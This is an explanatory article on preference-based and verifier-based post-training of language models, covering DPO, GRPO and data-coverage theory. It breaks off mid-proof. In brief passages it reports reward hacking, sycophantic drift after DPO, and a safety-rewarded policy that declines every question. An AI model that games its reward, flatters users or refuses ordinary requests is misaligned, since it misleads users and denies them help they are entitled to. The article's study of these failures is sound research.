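# Exploration and Data Coverage as Limits on Offline Alignment Methods

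## How language models are trained from preferences and from verifiers

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Its developers then shape how it answers requests, in a phase called post-training. This phase usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model then learns from judgments about which of two answers is better or whether a solution is correct. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses and judgments collected beforehand. In online training, the current model produces new responses as training proceeds, and a grader scores them.

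Offline training is simpler to run, but it provides no evidence about how good a response outside the dataset would have been. What a model can learn from only the responses already collected depends on how the two kinds of training work. They share most of their mathematics.

Many developers use both preferences and verifiers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes training in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which is an offline method, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which programs check many of the answers. The models improved at each stage. *PaperGym* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the dominant form of post-training for reasoning tasks. DPO remains in use, though Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training that it is a way to get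 a solid model but not the best one.

### Policies and preferences

A prompt $x$ is the text a model receives. A response $y$ is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model produces one at a time. The policy $\pi$ is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response to a prompt. This probability is the product of the individual token probabilities, so it can be computed for any text, and offline training relies on computing it for text that a person or another model wrote. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that alignment training starts from, usually one that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

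Preference data consist of a prompt, two responses and a record of which one an annotator chose. The annotator may be a person or another AI model. To turn such choices into scores, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

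$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO relies on this property.

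Real preferences fit the model only roughly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) consider it unreasonable to assume the model holds for data pooled from many annotators, but they do so for most of their analysis, as the field generally does.

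A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers commonly build one by copying the language model and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to maximize the probability of the recorded choices given its scores, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences.

### The objective

Given a reward, the standard aim of alignment training is to find the policy that maximises

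$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

with both terms averaged over prompts. The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy itself produces. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over the policy's own responses: zero when the two models agree, and large when the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the price of departure. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one lets it chase reward.

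Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response scores highest. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety reward, which a policy tends to maximise by declining every question. Errors in the reward model add to the problem, because a strongly optimised policy can drift towards repetitive, ingratiating text that scores well. The penalty limits this drift by counting against such text, provided the reference model seldom produces it.

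### From the objective to DPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to pursue this objective with neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. Since the KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, the whole objective is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of

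$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \;-\; \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The two subtracted terms add up to the logarithm of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $\exp(r/\beta)$, which is the reference probability reweighted by reward. Apart from a constant, the average is therefore the KL divergence between the policy and a reweighted copy of the reference model. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the reweighted copy:

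$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10%, and B's reward is higher by 2. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives B about 45% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$ about 86%. Because the formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, a response with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, and a response with a tiny probability needs a much higher reward than the others to become common.

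The next step is to solve the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt, through $Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible because it requires a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels.

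What remains is a prediction of human choices in terms of two policies. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, and asking for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\log \rho_\theta(x,y^+) - \log \rho_\theta(x,y^-)] \big) \Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

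Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. This is an ordinary classification loss on pairs. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and each response in a pair has a probability of one half of being preferred. Each update then raises the log probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The updates are large for pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly and shrink as the ranking becomes correct.

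The original objective averages over responses that the policy produces, while the DPO loss averages over responses in the dataset. The two have the same solution under ideal conditions, but with a finite dataset the loss contains no term for any response outside it. Training still changes the probabilities of those other responses, because all responses share the network's parameters and the probabilities must sum to one, but no preference judgment directly determines how they change.

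### The online loop

Online training optimizes the original objective by repeatedly sampling responses from the current model, grading them, and updating the model to make well-graded responses more probable. For years the usual algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network alongside the model to predict the reward, and reinforces a response according to how far its reward exceeds the prediction. The second network is typically about as large as the model itself, so training it takes a lot of extra memory and compute.

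*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, replaced the second network with a comparison inside a group. In its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question $G$ times. A grader gives the answers rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

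The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much in a single update, and a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, as in the objective above.

GRPO is now commonly used with verifiers, which are programs that grade a response directly. The reward is then usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is nearly 4, so training reinforces a rare success strongly. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the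 question affects that training step only through the KL penalty.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows the loop at scale. DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without SFT. Rules checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a compiler ran solutions to programming problems against test cases. A second reward, with the same weight, was for correct formatting. No person wrote or ranked any of the reasoning that the training reinforced. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

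### Where responses come from, and where judgments come from

Discussions of "offline" and "online" methods often confuse who produces the responses with where new grading information comes from. The choice of loss does not determine either one. *DeepSeekMath* makes part of this point by splitting every method into a source of data, a reward function and an algorithm that combines them. Developers can apply the DPO loss to fresh samples from the current model, and *Humanline* (2025) describes an offline form of PPO that trains on static data and performs about as well as offline DPO.

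Some training falls between offline and online. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varied how many training updates pass before the copy of the model that generates responses is updated to match the copy in training. If the generating copy is never updated, the method is ordinary offline DPO, which performed much worse than the online and "semi-online" versions. Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not strictly online, since DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them across 16 updates.

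Fixed datasets also differ in where their responses come from. The DPO pairs in *DeepSeekMath* came from the model that was about to be trained. For half of the Olmo 3 preference data, Qwen3-32B, a large model from another developer, wrote the chosen responses, and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The source of the pairs can have side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

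The table separates the two questions for the four settings that matter most here.

| Setting | Who produces the responses | What grades them | New samples? | New judgments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | People or models, before training | Annotators, before training | No | No |
| Online training against a reward model fitted to the same fixed data | The current model | The reward model | Yes | No |
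| Online DPO with fresh labels | The current model | Annotators, during training | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiers | The current model | A program or checker | Yes | Yes |

Online training against a reward model fitted to fixed data collects no new human judgments, though it is easily mistaken for learning from experience. The policy generates new responses and the reward model scores them, but no annotator has seen them. Each score is extrapolated from the old comparisons and may be inaccurate for a response unlike anything in them. Swamy and colleagues explain this with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. The reward model is a processed form of the preference data, so sampling from the policy adds no information about human preferences beyond what those data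 contain.

They also proved that fitting a reward model and optimising against it produces the same policy as training on the pairs directly. This holds under idealised conditions, where the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and both training steps reach their exact optimum. To test this, they fitted a reward model to a dataset of human preferences between summaries, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 25. This online version outperformed offline DPO, which used the same preference data, starting model and settings. New samples can therefore help without new human judgments, so an advantage for online training does not prove that the model has learned anything new about what people want.

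Fresh labels add information. Xiong and colleagues proposed an iterative form of DPO in which the current policy produces responses, a person or an external model compares them, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. Whether an AI annotator adds information depends on the source of its knowledge. A large general model used as a judge carries information from its own training that the preference dataset lacks, whereas a reward model fitted to that dataset does not. Developers can also update the reward model during training. In one variant of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* repeatedly retrained the reward model on samples from the current policy, mixed with 10% older data, because the old reward model might no longer be adequate once the policy had changed. The labels were based on whether the final answers were correct, so each round added new information.

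Verifiers can provide new judgments with little effort, as long as someone can write the check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) justifies omitting a reward model on the grounds that every training prompt had an unambiguous programmatic test and that noise from a learned reward could have swamped the signal. Requests for advice or for a well-written letter have no such test. When DeepSeek later trained the full DeepSeek-R1 for general use, it kept the rule-based checks for reasoning problems and scored helpfulness with a reward model fitted to 66,000 preference pairs. In that final stage of reinforcement learning, the checks provided new judgments on mathematics and code, while the helpfulness scores depended on comparisons collected beforehand. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer exposure could lead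 to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in ways its designers did not intend.

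## What it means for data to cover a behaviour

Whether a fixed dataset is enough for training depends on how well its responses match those that a better policy would give. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this "coverage" and measure it with probability ratios.

### Learning without trying

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In the offline version, the agent learns from a record of states, actions and rewards produced by another policy, called the behaviour policy. It cannot try actions itself until training is over. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medical treatment as an example. Patient records show what happened under the treatments that doctors chose, and it would be dangerous to let a half-trained policy experiment on patients.

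If the dataset does not show how to reach a high reward, the agent may have no way to find out. Levine and colleagues say that no offline algorithm can address this problem, and they assume that the data are adequate. Even with adequate data, the agent can only improve on the behaviour policy by acting differently from it, so it must estimate the results of actions that the dataset may not include.

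Many algorithms store these estimates in a value function $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. They train it towards the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the recorded next state, $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards, and $a'$ is the action that the policy in training would choose in $s'$. If the record contains no example of that action, the target includes a guess, and training passes the guess back to the estimates for earlier states. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting inaccuracy extrapolation error.

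These errors need not be overestimates on average, but choosing the action with the highest estimate favours overestimates. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. An online agent would try that action, receive nothing and lower its estimate. An offline agent gets no such correction, so its policy keeps moving towards actions the value function overrates.

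Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated hopping robot. In one experiment, two agents trained with the same algorithm on identical data, but only one chose the actions in the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the data came from a trained expert. The offline agent soon began choosing actions that the expert did not take, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

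More data of the same kind did not solve this. Levine and colleagues show that another simulated robot's performance rose and then fell sharply as training went on, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall. On Atari video games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the offline algorithms of the time scored below the policy that had collected their data. The method that performed best restricts the agent to actions resembling those in the dataset.

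Alignment training is simpler in one respect, because the next state is always the text so far plus one token. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a whole response as a single action. There is no environment to predict, and neither DPO nor fitting a reward model involves a chain of value estimates. The only estimates that must go beyond the data are the rewards of responses unlike any in it, which come from a reward model or from the reward function implied by a DPO policy.

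### The ratio of target to data probability

Let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the process that generated the dataset gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. When developers sample their pairs from the reference model, $\mu$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. When another model writes the responses, as Qwen models did for half of the Olmo 3 preference data, the two differ, and the dataset may cover responses that the reference model would rarely give.

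For a policy $\pi$, the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ shows how much more often the policy gives a response than the data process does. A coverage coefficient condenses these ratios into one number. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the largest ratio, with the reference model as $\mu$:

$$C_{\max}(\pi) = \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

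Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the average ratio over the policy's own responses:

$$C_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$C_{\max}$ and $C_{\text{avg}}$ both equal 1 when the policy and the data process are identical, and both are infinite if the policy can give a response that has probability zero under $\mu$. (A response that neither gives counts as a ratio of 0.) An average cannot exceed a maximum, so a small $C_{\max}$ implies a small $C_{\text{avg}}$, but $C_{\max}$ can be large even when $C_{\text{avg}}$ is small. For example, if a policy gives some response one time in a million and the data process gives it one time in a trillion, $C_{\max}$ is at least a million, but that response adds only 1 to $C_{\text{avg}}$.

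A simple example has one prompt and three possible responses. The reference model, which also produces the data, gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. The target policy gives them with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The ratios of target to reference probability are about 0.08, 0.13 and 900, so $C_{\max}$ is 900. The average ratio under the target policy is $0.05 \times 0.08 + 0.05 \times 0.13 + 0.9 \times 900$, or about 810. Response C accounts for almost all of this average because the target policy usually gives C and the reference model almost never does.

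The KL penalty limits how large the ratio can become for the best policy under the standard objective. That policy multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$, so if rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no ratio can exceed $\exp(R/\beta)$. This limit can be large, about 22,000 when $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

A developer can compute the ratio between two known models for any given response. However, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the coefficient of the best policy is impossible to compute exactly from data, because nobody knows that policy before training. Offline guarantees therefore depend on a condition that their users cannot fully check.

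### Which policies the data must cover

Coverage conditions also differ in the policies they apply to. The strictest is global coverage, or all-policy coverage, which bounds the ratio for every policy under consideration:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

Global coverage was the classical assumption. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how, given global coverage and a condition on the value functions, a standard offline algorithm can find a near-optimal policy using a number of samples that does not depend directly on the number of states. The assumption is extreme for language models. If the policies under consideration include one that always gives the rarest response, $C_{\text{glo}}$ must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$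 sequences of 100 tokens, so the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-470}$.

Single-policy coverage bounds the ratio only for one target policy $\pi^*$:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C^*$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues about this coefficient, for a finite number of states and with $\pi^*$ as the optimal policy. If $C^*$ is finite, a number of samples proportional to $C^*/\epsilon^2$ is enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal reward. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy in the worst case. Huang and colleagues let the target be any policy, so an algorithm with a single-policy guarantee can still compete with the best policy that the data cover. Such guarantees usually need pessimism, which means scoring a response low when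 the data contain little evidence about it.

Local coverage lies between these two conditions. Song and colleagues bound the ratio for every policy within a KL distance $\varepsilon$ of the reference model, which is also their data source:

$$\max_{\pi:\; \mathbb{E}_x \mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon}\; \max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon}$$

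Their theorem separating DPO from online training depends on the difference between this condition and the global one. The table gives the smallest constant that satisfies each condition in the three-response example, where the target's KL divergence from the reference model is about 5.9.

| Condition | Policies it applies to | Smallest constant |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Every policy, including one that always gives C | 1,000 |
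| Local, $\varepsilon = 5.9$ | Policies as far from the reference model as the target, or closer | About 900 |
| Single-policy | The target | 900 |
| Local, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Policies close to the reference model | About 37 |

Global coverage implies local coverage at every distance and single-policy coverage for any target. Local coverage implies single-policy coverage only if the target lies within the chosen distance. The converses of these implications do not hold. The best policy under the standard objective always lies within $R/\beta$ of the reference model, because beyond that distance the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward.

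Song and colleagues point out that a small KL distance does not ensure a small ratio. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a policy can raise the probability of C from 0.001 to almost 0.04, a ratio of 37. If C's reference probability were one in a million, the same KL limit would allow a ratio of about 12,000. KL divergence weights the logarithm of each ratio by the policy's probability, so a huge ratio on a response that remains uncommon adds little to the divergence.

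### Coverage of features instead of responses

All these conditions treat responses as unrelated to each other. Feature-level coverage takes account of what they have in common. Suppose a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$ describes each response, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The data then need to vary enough to determine the weights. Song and colleagues use the condition

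$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\phi(y)^{\top}\, \Sigma_\mu^{-1}\, \phi(y)\right] \le C_\pi, \qquad \Sigma_\mu = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\phi(y)\,\phi(y)^{\top}\right]$$

with the prompt left out for simplicity. The expression is large when the policy's responses have features in directions where the data have little.

In their example, three responses have the features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the dataset contains only the first two. The third lies on the line through the other two, so its reward must be twice the second reward minus the first. If the first two rewards are 10 and 5.5, the third is 1. For a policy that always gives the third response, the ratio of probabilities is infinite, but the feature coefficient is only 10 when the data is split evenly between the first two responses.

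Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define a feature-level measure of coverage that compares how much the features vary under the two policies. They show that it never exceeds the maximum ratio and may be much smaller, so response-level coverage implies feature-level coverage but not the reverse. Relying on feature-level coverage requires the stronger assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A large network learns its own features, and human preferences may not be a weighted sum of them.

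### Three meanings of "absent"

People call a response "absent" in three situations that have different consequences. It may be missing from the recorded dataset, it may be so improbable that a given number of samples is unlikely to produce it, or it may have a probability of exactly zero.

A dataset may lack a response that the reference model gives often, for instance because another model wrote the data. A few new samples from the reference model would produce that response. But sampling never produces a response that has zero probability under the reference model. The set of responses with probability above zero is the model's support.

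Language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero. They turn a score $z_i$ for each token into a probability with the softmax function, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is positive for any finite scores. Zeros arise mainly when a developer restricts sampling to the most likely tokens or when the computer rounds a tiny number down to zero. In principle, nearly every possible text is therefore in the support of nearly every model, and the sampling budget is usually what matters in practice.

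A response with probability $p$ is missing from $n$ independent samples with probability $(1-p)^n$. Response C in the example has $p = 0.001$, so a dataset of 2,000 samples would not include it about 13.5% of the time. If $p$ were one in a million, 2,000 samples would include the response only about 0.2% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 3 million samples, compared with about 3,000 for C. Foster and colleagues interpret $C_{\max}$ for the best policy as roughly the number of responses one must draw from the reference model to get a high reward by chance.

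Seeing a response once or twice is also not enough to learn its value. The 2,000 samples make 1,000 preference pairs, and C appears in them about twice on average. Winning both comparisons would be weak evidence that C is better, since under the Bradley-Terry model a response only as good as its rivals would win both a quarter of the time.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, build the sampling budget into the definition. Their coverage profile is the probability that a response from the target policy has a ratio of at least $N$:

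$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the model that produces the samples, and a low value of the profile means good coverage. In the example, the profile is 0.9 at $N = 100$ and zero at $N = 1{,}000$. Best-of-N sampling draws about $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues proved that the profile determines, up to constant factors, how well this method can do.

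The coverage profile can also differ greatly from the maximum ratio. Chen and colleagues consider a model that copies the observed frequencies in data where a rare outcome never appears. If the outcome has a probability of 0.001, about 37% of datasets with 1,000 samples will lack it, and a model fitted to one of those datasets gives it probability zero. The maximum ratio and the KL divergence are then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.001 for any $N$ of 2 or more, because the model misses one response in a thousand. This omission is minor if the rare outcome is one of many acceptable answers, but serious if it is the only good answer.

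KL divergence bounds the coverage profile only loosely. Chen and colleagues show that $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is at most the KL divergence divided by $\log(N/e)$. For the target in the example at $N = 1{,}000$, this bound is almost 1, while the true value is zero. When they trained models on a graph reasoning task, KL divergence improved steadily while coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage was better than KL divergence at predicting pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ sampled answers is correct.

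### Tokens and whole responses

A reference model can cover every token of a response well but cover the whole response very poorly. Suppose a good answer has 100 tokens and the reference model gives each one a probability of 0.9, given the tokens before it. The complete answer then has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.000027. For a target policy that always gives this answer, the ratio of target to reference probability is only 1.11 at each token but about 38,000 for the sequence.

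Foster and colleagues define a token-level coefficient as the largest ratio for any next token after any preceding text:

$$C_{\text{tok}}(\pi) = \max_{h,\,x,\,y_{1:h}} \frac{\pi(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})}$$

For responses of $H$ tokens, the sequence-level coefficient is at most $C_{\text{tok}}^H$, and it can reach that bound. If the token-level coefficient is 2, the sequence-level coefficient can be as large as $2^H$, which is about $10^{30}$ for 100 tokens. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm whose running time depends on the token-level coefficient. It returns to partial responses and explores from there, and its guarantee assumes that the best policy has a particular linear form. Ordinary sampling of complete responses is still limited by the sequence-level coefficient.

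*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares two coverage coefficients, one for whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions, and one for individual state-action pairs. The state-action coefficient is never larger than the trajectory coefficient and can be exponentially smaller, because many trajectories may pass through the same state. The paper proves that the state-action coefficient governs how much data is needed to learn from rewards for whole trajectories, and extends the result to DPO. However, this coefficient is smaller only when different histories can lead to the same state. A robot can reach one position by many routes, but in text generation the state is usually the prompt plus every token so far, which only one history can produce. The final state and action then identify the entire response, so the two coefficients are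 equal.

The probability of one exact wording can also understate how well a model covers a behaviour, since most behaviours have many wordings. If 10,000 different correct answers each have a probability of 0.000027, the model solves the problem about 27% of the time. A target policy that gives only those answers, in the same proportions as the reference model, has a ratio of about 3.8 for each, while a target that always gives the same one has a ratio of about 38,000. Almost any specific long answer will be missing from a dataset, so the total probability of all responses that count as the behaviour is a more useful measure.

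## Why DPO needs broader data than online training against a reward model

DPO and online training against a reward model can start from the same preference data and pursue the same objective, but they need different coverage. Song and colleagues proved in 2024 that DPO's guarantee requires global coverage, whereas local coverage is enough for online training if the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits. The difference arises because the DPO loss does not determine the total probability of responses outside the data. Online training samples from the current model, so its KL penalty takes into account any of these responses that the model has started to produce.

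### How probability leaks to a response nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model, which also produces the data, generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability 0.5 each and never generates $y_3$. Annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ 75% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under the standard objective generates $y_1$ with probability 0.75 and $y_2$ with probability 0.25, and never generates $y_3$.

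The two reference probabilities are equal and cancel in the DPO loss, which then depends on the policy only through the ratio $\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2)$. A ratio of 3 to 1 matches the recorded preferences exactly and minimizes the loss. The policy with probabilities 0.675, 0.225 and 0.1 keeps that ratio, so it has the same loss as the correct policy, although a tenth of its output is $y_3$, which no annotator has compared with anything. A policy that gives $y_3$ 99% of the time also has the same loss if it keeps the 3 to 1 ratio between $y_1$ and $y_2$.

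| Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | Predicted preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$ | KL divergence if the reference never gives $y_3$ | KL divergence if the reference gives $y_3$ one time in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.675, 0.225, 0.1 | 75% | Infinite | 1.17 |
| 0.0075, 0.0025, 0.99 | 75% | Infinite | 13.6 |

The DPO loss uses the reference model's probabilities only for responses in the dataset. Online training computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, and about one sample in ten from the policy with the 10% leak is $y_3$. If the reference model gives $y_3$ one time in a million, each of those samples enters the average as 11.5. Among all policies with the 3 to 1 ratio, the penalty is smallest when $y_3$ has a probability of about 1.1 in a million, close to its reference probability. The DPO loss is the same for all of these policies,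 so even a small KL penalty would push the policy towards removing the leak. In practice, the penalty can act only on leaks that appear in the samples, and a 0.1% leak would be missing from 100 samples about 90% of the time.

Earlier the same year, Xu, Fu and colleagues gave a similar example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). Their dataset holds a single comparison, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and a third response, $y_3$, never appears. A policy that gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, while exact online optimisation produces only $y_1$. They also proved that every policy online training against a reward model can reach minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies minimising the DPO loss can't be reached by online training. Their example depends on $y_1$ always winning, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires an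 infinite difference in reward. Song and colleagues showed that the problem remains with bounded rewards and noisy preferences.

These examples show that the DPO loss permits a leak, but not that training produces one. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) question whether DPO would ever return the policy that Song and colleagues construct. A small simulation by Xu and colleagues suggests that leaks do happen. They trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using preference data that covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. In one case, DPO raised the probability of an uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

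### The theorems

Let $r^*$ be the true reward, which lies between $-R$ and $R$, and let $\hat r$ be the learned one. In online training $\hat r$ is the reward model. In DPO it is the reward that the policy implies, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Song and colleagues make the same accuracy assumption for both methods:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)^2\right] \le \delta$$

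The learned reward is assumed to be accurate on average for the reference model's responses. This assumption is generous because preferences show only differences between rewards.

The accuracy assumption is still not enough for DPO. Song and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 shows that if global coverage fails because the reference model never gives some possible response, at least one policy satisfies the assumption but scores minus infinity on the standard objective. The proof multiplies the best policy's probabilities by $\exp(-\sqrt{\delta}/\beta)$ and gives the remainder to the uncovered response, which makes the KL divergence infinite. In the example above, the factor is 0.9, which corresponds to a typical reward error of about 0.105. For the same error, a smaller $\beta$ allows more probability to move to the uncovered response. At $\beta = 0.1$, a typical error of 0.1 allows 63% to move.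 They also proved a similar result for identity preference optimization (IPO), another offline method that learns from pairs.

Song and colleagues point out that the equivalence researchers often claim between DPO and online training requires $\hat r$ to be accurate for every response, including those absent from the data, which supervised learning cannot ensure.

With global coverage, DPO does have a guarantee. Let $J(\pi)$ be the value of the standard objective under the true reward and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Theorem 4.1 then gives

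$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}} \sqrt{\delta}\big)$$

The proof uses the fact that each method's policy $\hat\pi$ is optimal for its own learned reward. It can therefore fall short of $\pi^*$ only through reward errors on responses that one of these two policies gives:

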